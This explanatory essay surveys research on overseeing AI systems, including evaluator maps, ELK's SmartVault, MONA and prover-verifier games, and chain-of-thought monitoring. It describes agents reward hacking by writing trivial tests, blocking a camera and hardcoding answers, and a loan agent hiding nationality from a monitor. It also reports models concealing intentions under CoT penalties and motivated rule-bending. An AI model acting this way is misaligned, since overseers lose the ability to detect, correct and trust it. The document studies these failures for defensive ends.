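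For images, the answers came from a model trained on human similarity judgements. In a blind study with 50 people, 58% preferred the resulting sets of images to ordinary sets from the same image generator, 32% preferred the ordinary sets, and the rest couldn't decide. Two thirds found the resulting sets more diverse. For images of a bear in a national park, the learned axes ran roughly from large bears to small ones and from rocky landscapes to green ones.

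People may disagree about what counts as similar. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which uses a related method, leaves such disagreements to future work.

### A map of what evaluators can judge

Researchers could use a map like this to study the evaluators. No published study appears to have done so, and the example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the idea.

Suppose an AI writes programs that assign nurses to shifts, and experienced programmers have ten minutes to decide whether each program obeys all the staffing rules. The trusted measure is a long series of tests that the programmers can't see. The researchers sort the programs into a grid by length and by how familiar the method is, with five bands for each. They keep eight programs per cell instead of one and make sure that some of the eight fail the tests, since a cell with only correct programs can't show whether people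 catch errors. Five programmers judge each program separately and state their confidence.

| Method | Under 50 lines | 50–99 | 100–199 | 200–399 | 400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Good | Good | Good | Good | Split |
| Minor variation | Good | Good | Good | Good | Split |
| Known methods combined | Good | Good | Good | Split | Split |
| Rare | **Wrong** | Good | Good | Split | Split |
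| New | **Wrong** | **Wrong** | Good | Empty | Empty |

In the cells marked "good", 90% of the programmers' judgements match the tests. In the "split" cells, the programmers often divide three to two, and 60% of their judgements match. In the "wrong" cells, they are 85% confident on average and mostly agree with each other, but only 30% of their judgements match. The search found no programs for the two empty cells.

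Across all the filled cells, 74% of the judgements match, but you can't tell from that figure that three cells are bad. In a split cell, an overseer can see the disagreement and ask for more evidence. In a wrong cell, only the tests reveal the problem, and a majority vote makes it worse. If five people judge independently and each is right 30% of the time, their majority is right only 16% of the time.

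The map's 23 filled cells require 920 judgements, or about 153 hours of work, and the results are still noisy. Even if the majority verdict were right 80% of the time in every cell, there would be about a three-in-four chance that it was right for half or fewer of the tested programs in at least one cell. The researchers would therefore need to use new programs to retest any cell with a suspiciously low score. Like sandwiching, the map can only cover tasks that somebody can already check.

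The closest published work is probably Bradley and colleagues' comparison of human and AI ratings. They tested the AI against the human ratings as the standard, and compared ratings across ranges of AI score rather than cell by cell. Researchers have also used quality-diversity search to collect varied prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but this maps the weaknesses of models rather than those of people.

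### Stanley and Lehman's case against objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of the researchers behind QDAIF, argue that measuring progress towards an ambitious goal tends to prevent people from reaching it. The steps that lead there often don't resemble the goal, so anyone who keeps only what looks like progress throws them away. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of someone 1,000 years ago who set out to build a computer. That person would probably not have started with vacuum tubes, although the first computers depended on them.

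*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* proposes pursuing whatever seems new and interesting instead of a fixed objective. Matuschak points out in notes on the book that this means giving up control over where the search ends. An artist may accept that, but a hospital that wants a treatment for sepsis probably can't.

The argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each user picked a favourite from a set of computer-generated pictures, the site produced altered copies, and the user picked again. Users could also continue from each other's published images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. It also cites a study in which an evolutionary search aimed at a single image failed to recreate pictures that users had already found. This is good evidence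 that a fixed target can mislead. However, the paper also notes that another training method can reproduce the images well if it starts with a suitable network, so the failure depended on the search method as well as the objective.

A search without a fixed objective still depends on someone's judgement. Picbreeder's users decided at every step which images to keep. The novelty search algorithm rewards solutions only for being different, but a user must define how to measure difference, as Mouret and Clune point out. In QDAIF, GPT-4 judged which poems were good. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) go further by having language models invent the objectives, but they keep an objective only if the agent trained on it does better at it than every other agent and than random behaviour. This fixed rule favours objectives that agents can learn, whether or not anybody cares about them.

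Earle and colleagues tested how much it matters who chooses the images by replacing Picbreeder's users with AI models. They judged the human collection more evocative and diverse, though they describe this judgement as instinctive. On their measure of visual variety, the AI models' choices scored 0.614 and random choices scored 0.612. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but noisy, nondescript images then spread through the collection. Like the users, the models had no fixed target, so removing the objective was not enough to produce the kind of images people had found interesting.

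Lehman also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems doing unexpected things, some brilliant and some reward hacking. It recommends well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgement for turning this creativity into discoveries. This position is more moderate than the book's and suits tasks where a mistake could hurt someone.

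### What a map can miss

The axes may leave out what matters. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. Axes learned from similarity judgements capture only differences that people notice, so two nurse-scheduling programs that look alike would be close together even if one broke the rules on night shifts.

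Designers can ask a language model to suggest axes, as *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does for robots, but its suggestions may leave out the same things the designers missed. Each added axis also multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with five bands would turn the 25 cells into 125, which would take more than 800 hours to fill and judge.

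MAP-Elites also keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell, so every cell can end up with a solution that exploits the judge's flaws and only looks good. In the QDAIF experiments, human ratings rose with the AI's quality scores up to 0.995 out of 1, but not beyond that. A version that scored opinion pieces by their similarity to a description of the task did worse. Its top-scoring texts nearly repeated the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

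One response is to improve the judge during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces a judge only when a challenger does better on separate examples with trusted labels. In some experiments, challengers also earn credit for rejecting work that the previous judge had accepted. For reviewing scientific papers, this produced a judge that was equally strict with human and AI authors. Like the map of evaluators, this method depends on trusted answers.

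Finally, a cell may be empty because no such solution exists or because the search failed to find one. In the 2026 comparison on creative writing, the newer method filled 52% of the cells and QDAIF filled 37%. A stronger agent might therefore fill the example's two empty cells, which are for long programs that use new methods, and nobody would know how well people can judge those programs.

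## Restricting agents to plans an overseer can follow

A developer who doesn't know how well people can judge unfamiliar solutions could train agents to avoid such solutions and keep to plans that an overseer understands. The agents would miss some good ideas, but they would also have fewer ways to go wrong unnoticed. The method fails if the overseer only thinks they understand a plan.

### Guarding a diamond

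In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for its owner to operate. A prediction model predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose video would get the best rating.

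People can directly judge a plan to lock a door, but if a plan consists of thousands of small adjustments to the machinery, they can judge only the predicted video, which shows the diamond on its pedestal. The video would look the same if the actions had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. A plan that did either would get the same rating as one that keeps the real diamond safe, so the search would not favor the safe plan.

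Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They also consider avoiding systems that choose plans people can't understand, but worry that such systems will be so effective that somebody builds them anyway. They would rather train the prediction model to report the information it has about the diamond.

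### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the option of avoiding incomprehensible plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes which rewards an action gets credit for. In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], with j running from i + 1 to the last step

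The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected total of all later rewards, discounted by γ. An early action therefore gets credit for making a high score possible later, even if nobody understands how it did so. MONA removes the second term and adds an overseer's forecast:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

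Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of tests it passes. The scores below are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Program's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they make the programming step easy. MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests. It then trains the programming step on the program's score.

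If the overseer scored both sets of tests 0.9, training with MONA would not push the agent towards either set, though the agent might still write trivial tests by habit. MONA can therefore prevent some reward hacking that the overseer can't detect.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the solution. Over ten training runs with each method, agents trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and earned more reward than MONA's agents, but their solutions did worse on separate, trusted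 tests. MONA's agents also tried writing simple tests during training, but they didn't learn to rely on them.

The second setting was loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then based its decision only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

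With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap did not change its score.

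The third setting is a simple version of the SmartVault problem. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects the box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole, and the second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent, given accurate approval, did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even when the approval was very noisy, they could find a planning distance long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

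These environments are deliberately simple. The language models took only two steps per task, and the researchers told the programming model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

#### Why the overseer can't look ahead

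If the overseer sees how a plan turns out before approving it, approval comes to depend on results, and the agent again gets credit for anything that produces good ones, including tricks that nobody understands. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to word applications so that the frozen model used nationality even though the text didn't state it.

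Farquhar and colleagues contrast this approach with a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025), who show overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's advice so that flattery is less likely to win approval. That can help when the problem is a single flattering answer, but in a longer task the agent could learn to set up consequences that look good.

Using a better forecaster than the overseer has a similar risk. If a prediction market estimated the future score of each rewritten loan application, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the application without learning why the traders expected a high score.

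### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA lets an agent take steps that its overseer would not have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises the MONA objective will do at least as well as an expert when the approval correctly estimates what would happen if that expert took over after the current step. The agent can find a better step than the expert would have chosen, as long as the overseer can see its value once it is proposed.

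AlphaGo's Move 37 would probably fail this condition, because top players first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. This would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a move that wins is good even if it surprises experts.

Where the score is only a proxy, an overseer can't be sure that a surprising plan with a high score is good. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 0.6. An agent also finds strange plans that all score 0.9, but some are truly worth 0.9 and the rest do harm worth −5. If a share q of the strange plans are good, choosing one is better on average when

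0.9q − 5(1 − q) > 0.6

This requires q to be above about 95%. If the bad plans were useless (worth 0) rather than harmful (worth −5), 67% would be enough. MONA therefore makes more sense for an agent that controls hospital treatment than for one that proposes molecules for a laboratory to test.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That judgement looks less sound now. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) discusses an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

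MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. An agent could also try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is promising, and the experiments with human judges show that people often accept convincing wrong answers. Developers therefore need to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They can also give the agent credit for rewards over the next few steps but no further, which generally improves performance but gives the agent more opportunity for reward hacking.

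### Provers and verifiers

An overseer can approve more good plans if agents explain them clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, using primary school maths problems with known answers.

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

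The researchers then set up a game, building on earlier work by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that convince it. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
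2. The verifier stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles.

The next round's verifier starts afresh, but its training examples include the latest sneaky solutions.

Let V′ be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
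- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A solution with a V′ of 0.5 earns the helpful prover 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards are the reverse. A correct but unconvincing solution earns the helpful prover −1, which is less than the −0.5 it gets for the convincing wrong one. Even so, a reward that put correctness first worked worse. The researchers suspect that it led the two provers to write in different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

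#### What happened to human checking

Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. The contractors took no part in the training, so it is encouraging that making solutions checkable for a small model also made them easier for people to check.

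The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Such a prover could help test overseers, because it produces errors that people might not think to plant.

The researchers got good results with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

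The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest developers might avoid it by letting one model reason freely and training a second model to turn the result into a clear justification.

The method needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, so it may help least with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people most need clear explanations. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write checkable solutions for such tasks, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

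### Penalties on written reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues had another reason to keep the justification separate, warning that any training pressure on a model's reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. Many models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading an agent's chain of thought can reveal far more than its actions and outputs do, and that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger model o3-mini. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward improved agents when training pressure was light, but with enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi explains this result and concludes that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

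Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports the effects of such a mistake in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

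As a rough illustration, suppose the model's reward hacks had grown by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. Undisclosed hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone reading the reasoning would still have found most of the hacks but missed about four times as many as before. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

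Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty in that run was an accident, so avoiding such penalties takes care. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It argues that they make the company's models harder to assess, and that later models could inherit the habit if they learn from the affected reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's own risk assessment relies little on readable reasoning.

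MONA would not have solved Google's problem if the reasoning and the answer counted as one step, because an unstated shortcut would still have scored best within that step. Treating them as separate steps would remove the incentive to use the reasoning to set up a shortcut, but a shortcut taken entirely in the answer would still earn reward.

#### Reasoning that nobody scores

Reasoning that isn't graded may not stay honest either. Baum argues that rewarding only results can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons for whatever earns the most reward. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to use a server, but using it would earn more reward even after the expected penalty. Sometimes the agent decides that the rule applies and obeys it, and sometimes it decides that the rule was meant for a different situation and uses the server. The second line of reasoning earns more reward,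 so training makes it more common, even though no grader reads it.

The overseer could read every word of this reasoning and find nothing concealed. The agent would seem to have made an honest mistake about the rule, and only the pattern across many cases would show that its mistakes usually benefited it. Baum's paper analyzes incentives, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

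Overseers may also have less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models may also be able to control the reasoning they do write. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

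### Whether a clear explanation is true

An explanation can be easy to follow without accurately describing how a model reached its answer. This may not matter in maths, where a computer-checked proof is valid even if its author guessed it. Kirchner and colleagues define a legible solution as one that people can check for correctness, however the model found it.

For many decisions, the real reasons do matter. The agent's account of the Welsh teacher's finances was easy to read, and each sentence could pass as a reasonable comment. The account was misleading because the teacher's nationality had determined which comments the agent made, and the agent never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models' written reasoning can also leave out what influenced their answers.

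The researchers exposed the loan agent by changing one fact and watching the result. An overseer can do this without trusting or even reading the agent's explanation. A hospital could change a patient's insurance type in a copy of the record and see whether the recommended treatment changes. If it does but the explanation mentions only blood pressure, the explanation is incomplete. The test works only for facts that someone thinks to change, and in free text it is hard to change one fact without altering others.

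Christiano and colleagues would instead train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about the SmartVault, such as whether the diamond is still there, using the prediction model's internal information. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, then hope that it still answers honestly in cases they can't judge.

Two different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. One translates the prediction model's information into human terms, and the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people mislabel 2 of 100 training questions, training favours the reporter that predicts their beliefs, because it matches all 100 labels and the translating reporter matches 98.

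Researchers can look for this difference on tasks where experts know the answer. They could train a reporter on non-experts' labels, then test it on questions that non-experts usually get wrong. An honest reporter would agree with the experts, while an imitator would repeat the non-experts' mistakes. Weak-to-strong experiments similarly test whether a student model avoids its teacher's errors.
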